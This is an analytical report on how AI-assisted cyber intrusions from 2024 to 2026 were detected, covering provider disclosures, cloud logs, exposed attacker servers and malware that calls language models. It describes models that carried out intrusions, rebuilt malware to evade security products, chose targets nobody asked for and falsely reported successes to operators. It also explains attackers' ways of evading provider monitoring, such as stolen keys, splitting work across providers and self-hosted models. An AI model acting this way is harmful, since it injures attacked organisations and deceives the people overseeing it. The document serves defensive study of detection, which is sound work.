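Anthropic raised a second difficulty three months later. It reported in September 2026 that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy lets an attacker hit more victims for less money, but it doesn't determine how much harm each one suffers. A detector tuned to orchestration could therefore work perfectly and miss some of the worst cases. Defenders still need the older kinds of signal to catch those.

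### Five operations without a stated trigger

The September report describes five cyber operations in detail. Two of them, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, were espionage. Anthropic considers GTG-20006 consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state group, and places the Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 in Changsha. GTG-50014 was a cluster of criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking criminal actor, and GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media in Europe.

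Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the activity in any of the five cases. It writes only that it "identified" or "observed" each actor. The omission looks deliberate, because the same report treats influence operations differently. Its introduction to that part says Anthropic will explain how it found the activity in each case. In the first, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic credits a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic may be more guarded about intruders because they would use the information, but it gives no reason.

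A provider can learn a lot about a group once it starts looking. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and knew that one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. It could also trace the group's research into security products from the first inspection of the software to a working exploit in the group's own lab. No target could have seen any of this, because nothing had happened on a target's network yet.

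GTG-10007 also provides better evidence of autonomy than a request rate. Some of its research and collection continued while the operators were away. Thirteen agents collected documents on a fixed schedule, which by itself is only automation. The vulnerability research is stronger evidence of autonomy because the model examined a product's code, guessed at a flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it and revised it after each failure.

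The group GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it. Spies traditionally had to spend time and money building new tools after being detected. GTG-20006's agents did this as a routine task, so an alarm on the target's side may hinder such a group less.

In such a loop, a file hash soon matches only the version that the group has stopped using. Anthropic says attackers can now outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", and the case gives no timings that would settle it. Changing a file doesn't change what an intruder does after getting in. GTG-20006 still had to register its own devices on victims' accounts and export whole mailboxes, and both actions can leave entries in the victims' logs.

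Repeated requests for a model to rework malware that a security product has just caught seem easy for a provider to notice. Anthropic had introduced methods for detecting malware modification a year earlier, after the case of a British ransomware seller. The report leaves out whether those methods caught GTG-20006.

### Stolen keys as cover

Three of the five operations ran at least partly on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist, working alone, ran a campaign entirely on stolen keys for a month, pursuing 42 targets and getting inside at least 14. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020 automatically switched to its victims' keys whenever it obtained them, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

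According to Anthropic, a thief can sell stolen keys, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and make the activity appear to come from the keys' owner. The third benefit matters most for detection, because much of what the provider knows about the account then describes the owner instead of the thief. The payment details belong to a real company, the account may have years of innocent history, and checking it against known attackers' details finds nothing if the thief has also hidden the source of the connection.

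The hacktivist went further by spreading requests over several keys, so that the requests mixed with the owners' traffic. Suppose a shop's customer service bot sends 10,000 requests a day and a thief adds 200. The daily total rises by 2 percent, less than it might on a busy Saturday. Any check of the account as a whole will probably miss this.

A stolen key doesn't change the content of the requests, so a classifier can still read all 200 requests about breaking into websites, and they should look stranger coming from a shop than from a security company. Anthropic doesn't say how its filters responded during the month-long campaign. They may have flagged nothing, or flagged single requests that looked like legitimate testing. They may also have led to bans on one key after another while the hacktivist moved to the next. Anthropic also doesn't say whether an owner complained.

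Account owners may notice stolen AI access because they pay the bill. In Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google describes thefts in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Charges that large are hard to overlook, but a theft that added only 2 percent to a company's bill could go unnoticed.

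### Models and requests that no single provider sees

When attackers use a stolen key, the provider still has their requests. But Google's reports from late 2026 describe attackers whose requests went to several companies or to none.

According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google found a China-linked espionage group using a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The group wanted exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors. If it had divided the work by task, one provider would have seen requests to fix a bug and another would have seen requests to write an email, so each company's classifier could have worked as intended without any company detecting the intrusion.

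The remedy is for providers to share what they find. In 2024, Microsoft promised to notify another provider if it detected a known group using that provider's models. This depends on somebody recognising the group first, so it helps more with tracked spies than with new criminals. Google has an advantage because it owns both a model and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. In TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, Google says it was able to see more after it linked misuse of Gemini to activity in the wild.

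Misuse is harder to detect when attackers run the models themselves. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German summary of the September report, describes a China-linked actor that broke into North American research institutions and set up freely downloadable models in their cloud accounts to avoid the blocks that commercial providers impose. No model company received the prompts. Only the institution whose account was being used was in a position to notice, and it would have had to spot a running model that its own staff had not installed.

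Resellers make it even harder to tell which provider's model an attacker used, because they stand between the attacker and the provider. One group in Anthropic's September report, GTG-50021, sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. An investigator who seized such a customer's computer would find instructions addressed to Claude and might ask Anthropic for records that never existed.

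As far as Google's account shows, its two best examples of autonomy were found without a model provider's records. The September report describes a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems and had agents plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. Mandiant investigated it as a break-in. Even so, Help Net Security reports that Google said at the time it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

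Ten weeks later, Google revised its view of at least one part of an attack. The latest of these reports, the November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes the change. According to Help Net Security, Google had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop. Its evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. The server held exploit_agent, a framework that compares a program's code before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, and then writes and runs an exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

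The server also held data stolen from victims, and a comment in a configuration file described the model keys as being for an exploit_agent "pilot". This is strong evidence of AI use but somewhat weaker evidence of autonomy, because the framework's design doesn't show whether a person stepped in. The framework was connected to several commercial models as well as local ones, so no single provider could have supplied the whole record.

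### The disclosures side by side

In the table of cases, "Not stated" means the provider published an account of the case without saying what first drew its attention. "None claimed" means the provider described AI as helping people and did not claim that it acted alone.

| Case | Stated trigger | Evidence of AI use | Evidence of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-linked groups (Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024) | Activity on infrastructure Microsoft already tracked | Requests to OpenAI's models | None claimed |
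| State-linked groups on Gemini (Google, January 2025) | Groups Google already tracked | Prompts to Gemini | None claimed |
| GTG-2002, extortion (Anthropic, August 2025) | Threat hunting, mentioned only in another chapter | Claude Code sessions | Claude chose methods, data and ransom sums |
| Chinese group in Vietnam (Anthropic, August 2025) | Threat hunting | Requests to Claude | None claimed |
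| North Korean job fraud (Anthropic, August 2025) | Public reporting, then private sharing | Requests to Claude | None claimed |
| North Korean malware campaign (Anthropic, August 2025) | Automatic ban before any prompt | None | None |
| Russian-speaking malware developer (Anthropic, August 2025) | Clio | Requests for malware code | None claimed |
| British ransomware seller (Anthropic, August 2025) | Not stated | Requests for malware code | None claimed |
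| GTG-1002, espionage (Anthropic, November 2025) | Automated alert | Claude Code records | Request rate; steps that depended on earlier results |
| GTG-20006, espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not stated | Claude Code workflows | Agents rebuilt malware after detection |
| GTG-10007, espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not stated | Claude workflows | Research continued while operators were away |
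| GTG-50014, extortion (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not stated | Claude sessions, some on stolen keys | Agents did nearly all the work in one affiliate's thefts |
| GTG-50020, theft from AI companies (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not stated | Claude sessions, some on stolen keys | Agents attacked websites unsupervised |
| GTG-50029, hacktivism (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not stated | Claude sessions on stolen keys | A framework of sub-agents did reconnaissance and checked findings |
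| Six-hour credential theft (Google, September 2026) | Mandiant's investigation of the break-in | A prompt and instructions for agents | Agents ran the scanning and fixed errors |
| exploit_agent (Google, November 2026) | Exposed server | Model keys in a configuration file | Framework writes and runs exploits by itself |

The records give a starting point for ten of the 16 cases. Six began with a known group or its infrastructure, public reporting, a break-in under investigation, or a server left open, rather than with the provider reading prompts. The other four began with provider monitoring, through two hunts, one bulk analysis and one automated alert. The stated starting point is not always the first observation. Incident responders such as Mandiant usually arrive after a victim has noticed something, so the real trigger in the Mandiant case was probably earlier.

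These numbers aren't rates, because the companies chose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, not as typical misuse. Companies rarely devote a chapter to routine automated bans, so the table probably understates how much the filters catch.

The difference between Anthropic's reports is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic gave a trigger for five of the six cases in the table in August 2025, counting the indirect mention of GTG-2002, but no trigger for five cases in September 2026. The later descriptions of what the attackers did were also longer, and the claims about autonomy were stronger. As a result, the public evidence on how providers detect these operations comes mostly from the older cases, most of which involved little autonomy.

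## What the attacked networks recorded

On 28 November 2025, someone broke into an organisation's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and gained administrator rights eight minutes later. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from CloudTrail, which logs requests made to an AWS account. Their report for Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, does not name the victim.

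### Two hours in a cloud account

The victim had left working access keys to its AWS account in publicly accessible storage. The storage held data for AI models and had a name typical of AI tools, and the intruder had been searching for such names. The keys belonged to a user with permission to read much of the account and change the code of its functions, the small programs that AWS runs on demand.

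The intruder used the keys to list resources across at least ten AWS services. By the sixth minute, the intruder was trying to take on roles, which are sets of permissions that a user can borrow temporarily. Some attempts worked. One of the victim's functions ran with administrator rights, and the intruder replaced its code three times. The first version targeted a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator. The last version created new keys for an administrator called frick. At minute 11, the intruder used frick's rights to create another administrator, backdoor-admin.

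The published timeline has no entry for the next 47 minutes. At minute 58, the intruder began calling AI models at the victim's expense through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting them. Sysdig calls this kind of theft LLMjacking. Over the following hour, the intruder called nine models, took over two more users and searched the account's stored secrets and databases.

At 1:42, the intruder tried five times to start a powerful machine with GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, but AWS had none free. The intruder then started a less powerful machine that cost $32.77 an hour. The intruder shut it down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark don't know why. At 1:51, the intruder lost access.

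Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack, made up of 14 sessions under borrowed roles and five user accounts. The sessions used only six roles, so there were 11 distinct roles and users. Spreading the activity across them still made the intruder harder to follow, especially as the network address changed with every request.

### Signals that fit any intruder

Several of these steps could have raised an alarm, whether the intruder was a person, a script or a model, but most of them also occur in legitimate activity.

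| Event in the log | Why it is suspicious | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|
| One user lists resources across ten services | Few jobs require a view of everything | Inventory and audit tools |
| New code in a function with administrator rights | The code inherits those rights | Developers fixing a bug |
| New access keys for existing users | Whoever made the keys can log in as those users | Staff replacing old keys |
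| First use of an AI model | Somebody may be stealing access | A team comparing models |
| Start of a large GPU machine | It is expensive and easy to resell | A team training a model |
| A new administrator called backdoor-admin | The name | Hardly anyone |

A developer might legitimately change a function and an administrator might legitimately replace a key, but one user who does both within minutes of surveying the whole account is probably an intruder. Sysdig's product has rules for both single events and suspicious sequences.

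Brucato and Clark list the rules that cover this attack, but they never say that any of them fired. They write that Sysdig "observed" the operation and that the intruder's access "was terminated", but not how the attack was first noticed or who ended the access. Sysdig sells detection tools, so it has an obvious reason to show that its rules match a dramatic attack. A match worked out afterwards is weaker evidence than an alert at the time.

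The timeline only slightly narrows down what triggered the response. The intruder kept access for 103 minutes after gaining administrator rights. If the early survey of the account triggered an alert, someone took more than an hour and a half to act on it. If the GPU machine was the trigger, the response took at most nine minutes.

The intruder began calling AI models 50 minutes after gaining administrator rights, so the calls are evidence that the intruder stole access to the models, not that AI ran the break-in. Before making the calls, the intruder checked whether the account recorded prompts and found that it didn't. The victim therefore knows which models the intruder called and when, but not what the intruder asked them.

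### Signs that a model was involved

HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* states that the attacker deployed language models within seconds of obtaining the keys. CloudTrail can't show that, since it doesn't record software running on the attacker's own computers. Brucato and Clark inferred that the attacker used AI from a few clues, each of which has at least one other possible explanation.

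The best-known clue is a set of 12-digit AWS account numbers. The intruder tried to borrow an administrator role in each account of the victim's organisation, but the list of targets also included three numbers from outside it. Two of these were 123456789012 and its reverse, 210987654321. Brucato and Clark consider this typical of AI hallucination.

The account number 123456789012 is a common placeholder in AWS documentation. A model trained on that documentation could easily produce it, but so could a person who copied an example and forgot to fill in the real number. The reversed number, 210987654321, fits a careless person less well, although someone who needed a second dummy number might reverse the first. The third number may belong to a real account, so it could have come from the intruder's notes on somebody else. The three attempts show that nobody checked the numbers against the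 victim's organisation, but an inattentive person could also have skipped that check.

A script that the intruder saved in the victim's storage contains a stronger clue. It was meant to set up the GPU machine, and one line tries to download training code from a GitHub repository under Anthropic's name. According to Brucato and Clark, no such repository exists. An outsider couldn't tell a missing repository from a private one, but a person would have little reason to write this line, and models often invent plausible addresses. The script also includes the comment "if exists" and continues if the download fails. Together, these details suggest that a model wrote the script, though a person may have uploaded it by hand.

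The weakest clue is the name "claude-session", which the intruder gave to one borrowed session. AWS lets whoever borrows a role name the session, and the intruder's other choices included "explore", "test" and "pwned". The name could mean that Claude was issuing the commands, but it could equally describe what the intruder wanted to steal, since the same intruder called several Claude models at the victim's expense and planned to create a user named "claude-bedrock-access". Ordinary developers who use Claude might well pick the same name.

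The new code also appeared faster than anyone could have typed it. The final version of the altered function is about 50 lines long, with comments in Serbian and careful error handling. In the timeline, the first attempts to assume roles come at minute six and the new code at minute eight. However, an experienced intruder could have had the code ready, since the method is well known and documented.

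The name "frick" appears in both the command that creates the keys and the labels for the results, which counts against a ready-made script. A reusable script would more likely have had a placeholder for the user's name and neutral labels. Someone or something apparently wrote, or at least edited, this version after learning who the administrators were. The author was most likely a model, though a person could have pasted in a chatbot's answers at nearly the same pace.

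The clues make it likely that a model wrote some of the code and supplied some of the commands, but they don't establish that it acted autonomously. Brucato and Clark suggest that the intruder used models to "make real-time decisions", but CloudTrail contains only the resulting requests. A person may have paused to think or take a break during the 47 minutes without an entry, or Brucato and Clark may have left out activity they didn't consider worth listing.

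### How a fabricated finding gets into a log

The intruder acted on the account numbers, and CloudTrail recorded the attempts on the two dummy accounts as failures. A target can record a model's fabrication only if the scaffold uses it in a request to a system that keeps logs. A fabrication that the model only reports, like the false successes that Claude reported to GTG-1002's operators, stays in the exchange between the model and its scaffold.

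Brucato and Clark found the reference to the nonexistent GitHub repository by reading a file, and they don't say that the script ever ran. If it had, the failed request would have gone to GitHub, and the victim would have seen it only if it was recording outgoing traffic.

Even a logged fabrication may be impossible to recognise. If a model invents a password for a real user, the log shows one failed login, as if the user had mistyped, because login systems don't normally record the passwords people try. If the model invents a username, the log usually contains a name that nobody at the organisation has ever had. Invented usernames, machine names and account numbers are therefore more useful to a defender than invented passwords.

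In login records, a wrong guess can look the same as a fabricated password. At the Mexican water utility described below, Claude listed likely passwords, some of them factory defaults and others based on the victim, and a script tried them all without success. Claude had not claimed that any of them worked, but a false claim would have led to the same failed attempts in the login page's records, if it kept any.

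An organisation knows its own account numbers, so it could easily set up an alert for requests to any others. The alert would also catch employees who paste examples from documentation, and it would need exceptions for business partners. It may become less useful against AI, since Brucato and Clark expect hallucinations to become rarer as attackers' tools improve. They use the odd account numbers to argue that AI took part, and they don't report that the failed attempts alerted anybody.

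### Operations found on the attackers' own servers

In several other cases, the attackers revealed themselves by leaving a server open. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking actor, either one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The actor looked for firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and tried common passwords.

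The campaign didn't involve AWS's infrastructure. AWS analysts discovered it during routine work, when they found a publicly accessible server that held malicious tools, AI-generated attack plans, source code and details of the victims. AWS doesn't say that any victim's alarm led to the discovery.

The server also held the evidence of AI use. The code's comments only repeated function names, and its author had put more effort into formatting than reliability, which hinted at AI use. The plans and notes were more direct evidence. They showed that the actor used at least two commercial AI services and once gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes a separate analysis that identified two of the models as DeepSeek and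 Claude, connected to the stolen data through a custom MCP server.

AWS describes an actor carrying out the models' plans, not an autonomous operation. The actor struggled when a network differed from what the plan assumed, and moved on when a target was well defended. The actor's notes record attempts that failed because software was patched or ports were closed. Some of those attempts probably left entries in the victims' logs.

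The attacks on Mexican government bodies were discovered in a similar way. According to Claims Journal (2026), researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, were testing new ways to monitor hackers online when they found publicly available evidence of several attacks. One set contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* reports that nine agencies were compromised and that researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from the attacker's servers.

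Anthropic apparently responded to this outside tip. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that the company investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The public account starts with Gambit's claims, though there may have been an earlier alert inside Anthropic.

The supposed victims have confirmed little, and SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it also had a reason to want attention. But other companies examined material from the attacker too. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a server with Claude logs, scanning records and about 150 gigabytes of stolen data, and dates the first activity to 27 December 2025. Someone therefore very likely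 broke into Mexican government systems with Claude's help, although the list of affected agencies is still disputed.

Gambit also asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to look at the attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated scripts. The intruder had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to the industrial equipment, recognised its importance and researched ways to log in. Attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the equipment.

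This is better evidence of autonomy than anything in the AWS case, because Claude picked a target the intruder had not asked about. The evidence again comes from the attacker's files. Dragos doesn't say whether the utility noticed the wave of failed logins, which should have been the most obvious event in its records. Oasis Security calls Claude a supporting tool that a persistent attacker talked into cooperating, while Check Point calls AI the operational core of the attack. Both descriptions can be true if a person kept supplying the goals and the model worked out most of the steps.

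Gambit made a similar discovery in August 2026. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* reports that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had exposed a server by mistake. The gang had used Cursor, a programming assistant, in break-ins at a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms.

Evidence from an open server can also correct an exaggerated account of an AI's role in an attack. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* covers Bissa scanner, an operation with more than 900 successful exploits and a server full of Claude Code transcripts. The DFIR Report, the security publication that analysed the server, found that Claude had helped the operator understand and repair the code, while a conventional scanner carried out the attacks.

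The case in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) is different because a victim did notice something. The attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, including prompts as vague as "recon this", after which Claude chose and carried out the steps. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies, but the server's owner was the one who exposed the attacker. The article does not explain how the owner spotted the intrusion.

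Victims' alarms may work more often than these cases suggest. An attacker's exposed server often contains prompts, transcripts or model keys, so anyone who finds it can often tell that AI was involved. A company that stops the same intruder in the first ten minutes may have nothing in its logs that mentions AI. It will probably treat the incident as an ordinary break-in and may not publish anything. Successful alarms are therefore likely to be missing from any collection of AI cases. Attackers who keep their servers closed are also likely to be missing, which may be why so many of the known ones seem careless. The attacker in the OALABS case, for example, had asked Claude to edit his CV, which had his full name on it.

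Targets sometimes stop an AI attacker. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for AWS credentials. It also reports that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

### How fast the intruders moved

Speed is the most quoted feature of the November case, and the hardest to interpret. Brucato and Clark measure the eight minutes from when the intruder took the keys, so the figure excludes the search for open storage. They also don't compare it with a typical human-led attack. Sysdig was already describing intruders as fast two years earlier, when it subtitled its *2023 Global Cloud Threat Report* "Cloud Attacks are Lightning Fast" (Clark, 2023). Every step in a cloud account is a request that software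 can send, so scripts have long been able to move through an account quickly.

Security companies often measure an intrusion's pace by breakout time, the time from first access to the first move to another machine. The eight minutes were instead the time it took to gain administrator rights within one account. An intruder who found an administrator's keys in the open storage would have had those rights immediately, with or without AI. A fair comparison would use human-led attacks on cloud accounts with similar weaknesses.

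Even a good average for human intruders would be hard to interpret now. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that attackers of all kinds used AI throughout 2025 to speed up their existing techniques. Recent figures for "human-led" intrusions therefore reflect some help from models, which makes the gap between people and AI look smaller than it is.

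Reports on the other cases give rough estimates of speed. Dragos says Claude identified the link to the water utility's industrial equipment within hours of the intruder entering the office network, and that the same work by hand takes "considerably longer". It also says AI cut the time to develop the intruder's tools from days or weeks to hours. One of these tools, used to control compromised machines, still took two days to go from a basic version to a polished one. The FortiGate actor got into an average of about 15 devices a day, but mass scanning and password guessing were automated long before language models.

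The speedup estimate for Aur0ra is the lowest. Gambit's Eyal Sela guesses in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* that AI made the gang "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At that rate, ten hours of work would take about 6 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 40 minutes. Many of the gang's commands failed at first, and people had to refine their instructions until they worked. An alert for superhuman speed would miss a gang like this, because its members were still reading the replies and typing the next request.

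## What captured code and malware reveal

Explicit references to AI are rare in network logs but sometimes appear in captured code. Some malware calls a model while it runs, so the file has to contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it. Other code runs without a model, and analysts can only infer from its style and mistakes that a model wrote it.

### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google described two programs that use a language model as they run. One, PROMPTFLUX, is a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that Google identified in early June of that year. Its "Thinking Robot" module periodically prompts Gemini for new code that antivirus software won't recognise, and instructs the model to return only the code. Another variant of PROMPTFLUX has Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour.

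PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had switched off the function that updates the program and had limited the number of calls to Gemini. Google judged that the malware couldn't yet compromise a device or a network. The filenames resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use, but Google did not link the malware to a particular group.

Because the malware can rewrite itself, a list of its file hashes would soon go out of date, as with GTG-20006's rebuilt malware. But the prompt to Gemini includes an instruction to keep the access key and the rewriting code in every new version, because the next rewrite would fail without them. The malware therefore has to send Google a working key each time it rewrites itself.

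In June 2025, Google saw APT28, the Russian state group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. The program poses as an image generator. While the user types requests for pictures, it sends its own prompts through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely downloadable model. In separate prompts, it requests commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and commands to copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers' server.

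Google called PROMPTSTEAL the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The queries are strong evidence of AI use, but not of autonomy. The prompts are fixed, and the malware never sends its findings back to the model, so the model can't use them to choose the next step. APT28 decided what to steal when it wrote the prompts, and it could have used ordinary commands instead.

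PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security company ESET, comes closer to acting on its own. Google explained in May 2026 that the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns a tap or a swipe, the malware performs it, and the cycle repeats with the new screen, so each choice depends on the result of the last one. Early reports described the malware using this loop only to keep its app pinned in the list of recent apps. Google believes the developers meant it to handle other goals too, because the goal is separate from the fixed prompt.

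### Keys and prompts as traces

Malware that depends on a commercial model usually carries an API key and at least one prompt, and defenders can search for both. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how the company's researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads, using YARA rules that matched the patterns providers use in their keys. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. They also searched for text structured like a prompt and used a small language model to flag any that seemed to have a malicious purpose.

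According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the samples with keys were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by accident. A key is therefore a poor sign of malice, but it is useful for narrowing a search. The researchers found several unknown samples, including MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. They found these samples by looking for traces of AI, which is unusual among the published cases, but they were searching a public collection of files, not investigating an intrusion in progress.

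Malware can contain prompts without using a model. FRUITSHELL, another program in Google's November 2025 report, contains prompts meant to mislead defenders' AI tools. An automated search for prompts could easily group FRUITSHELL with PROMPTSTEAL, so an analyst has to check whether the program sends its prompts to a model.

Keys also give a provider a way to interfere. If the provider revokes the key, the malware loses whatever functions it needed the model for. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, but how well this works depends on how the malware reaches its model:

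| Malware | Route to a model | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, with a key in the code | Google |
| PROMPTSTEAL | An open model on Hugging Face, probably with stolen keys | Hugging Face or the keys' owners |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, with a key that the operators can replace remotely | Google, until the operators supply another key |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already installed on the victim's machine | The victim or the tools' provider |

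QUIETVAULT steals passwords and access tokens from programmers, and attackers have used it in real operations. It prompts the victim's own AI tools to search for more secrets, so the AI provider would probably see requests from a legitimate customer. However, the malware contains the prompt, and it posts what it steals to a public GitHub page, where the victim or an outsider might notice it.

### An AI service as a mailbox

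Contact with an AI company's servers doesn't prove that a model did anything. Microsoft (2025) described a backdoor called SesameOp, which its incident responders discovered in July 2025 while investigating an intruder who had been in a network for several months. The responders already knew that the intruder was hiding malicious libraries inside Visual Studio utilities, which are tools for programmers, and they found SesameOp by searching for other utilities that loaded unusual libraries.

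Malware normally gets its commands from a server that the attacker controls. The SesameOp backdoor instead got them through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom AI assistants. The attacker left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor retrieved them, ran them on the infected machine and posted the encrypted results to the same account. The exchange did not involve a model. Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the account and found only limited calls to the API.

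A person could have typed every command in this attack, even though the main component is named OpenAIAgent.Netapi64, carries an OpenAI key, and contacts OpenAI's servers. An analyst in a hurry could easily have called it an AI attack because of those details.

OpenAI would also have had trouble recognising the activity, since a classifier that looks for malicious prompts would have found only encrypted text. But the backdoor labelled its entries with the names of infected machines, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. OpenAI's records might therefore have helped to identify other victims, though Microsoft doesn't mention whether they did. OpenAI disabled the key and the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

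Microsoft also published a search that lists every program on a network that connects to OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days. The list will be long at a company that builds AI products, where the connections worth investigating are those from programs with no reason to use AI. PROMPTSTEAL is harder to catch this way because it poses as an image generator, which people expect to contact an AI service.

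### The zero-day with an invented score

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had prepared an exploit, and it believed they had used AI to develop it. The exploit was a Python script for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. The attackers would still have needed valid usernames and passwords. Several well-known criminal actors were working together and planned to use the script on a large scale.

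Google found the flaw while analysing exploits connected to this campaign. It wrote that its "proactive counter discovery" may have prevented the attack, but it didn't explain how it had learned of the plan or obtained the exploits. It based its judgement about who or what wrote the code on signs of AI, but nothing in its account suggests that those signs led it to the script.

SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their use of the exploit. If so, the errors hindered the criminals without exposing them. Google informed the software's maker, and users now have a patch.

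Google had "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It had no prompts to examine, because it doesn't believe they used Gemini, but the script contained many teaching-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented severity score.

The score is the most interesting of these clues. Security professionals rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS, and a flaw's public record usually includes its score. A zero-day has no public record, so whoever or whatever wrote this script must have supplied the score. A person can estimate one with a public calculator, but an attacker gains little by grading a flaw before exploiting it. Google calls the score hallucinated but doesn't give the number or explain how it ruled out a human estimate.

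The other stylistic clues are weaker. Models learned to write explanatory comments and tidy code from tutorials that people wrote, and some people still write that way. In this case, the criminals also had a practical reason to include a help menu, since their partners might have needed to learn how to use the script.

Google's argument that AI also found the flaw rests partly on the type of mistake. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the two-factor rule. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss a contradiction like this. A model can notice it by reading the code, but so can a person. If a person found the flaw and had a model write the exploit, the script could look exactly the same.

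Comments are better evidence when they reveal what the attacker asked for. Russia-linked intruders used malware called CANFAIL against Ukrainian organisations, and comments in its source code identify blocks that are never used. Google infers that the attacker asked a model for a lot of inactive code to hide the malicious part, and that the model added the labels. A person trying to hide malicious code would be unlikely to label the filler. A related program, LONGSTREAM, needlessly checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, which also looks like filler. This repetition is less specific to AI, because a simple script could also generate it.

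### How much an invented score should count

The value of a clue depends on how often it appears in AI-written code and how often it appears in code that people write without AI. Google published no such rates, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model wrote an exploit. Suppose also that 10 percent of AI-written exploits contain an invented score, compared with 0.5 percent of human-written ones. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

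P(AI | score) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.005 × 0.50) = 0.05 / 0.0525 ≈ 95%

Suppose models wrote 1,000 exploits and people wrote another 1,000, and that 100 of the models' exploits and 5 of the people's include an invented score. If an analyst picks one of these 105 exploits at random, the chance that a model wrote it is 100 out of 105, or about 95%.

The probability depends heavily on the assumptions. If 2 percent of human authors made up a score, it would fall to 83 percent. If the analyst had started from a probability of 10 percent instead of 50, the original rates would give only 69 percent. A missing score would lower the probability only slightly, from 50 percent to about 47, since most AI-written exploits in this example don't have one.

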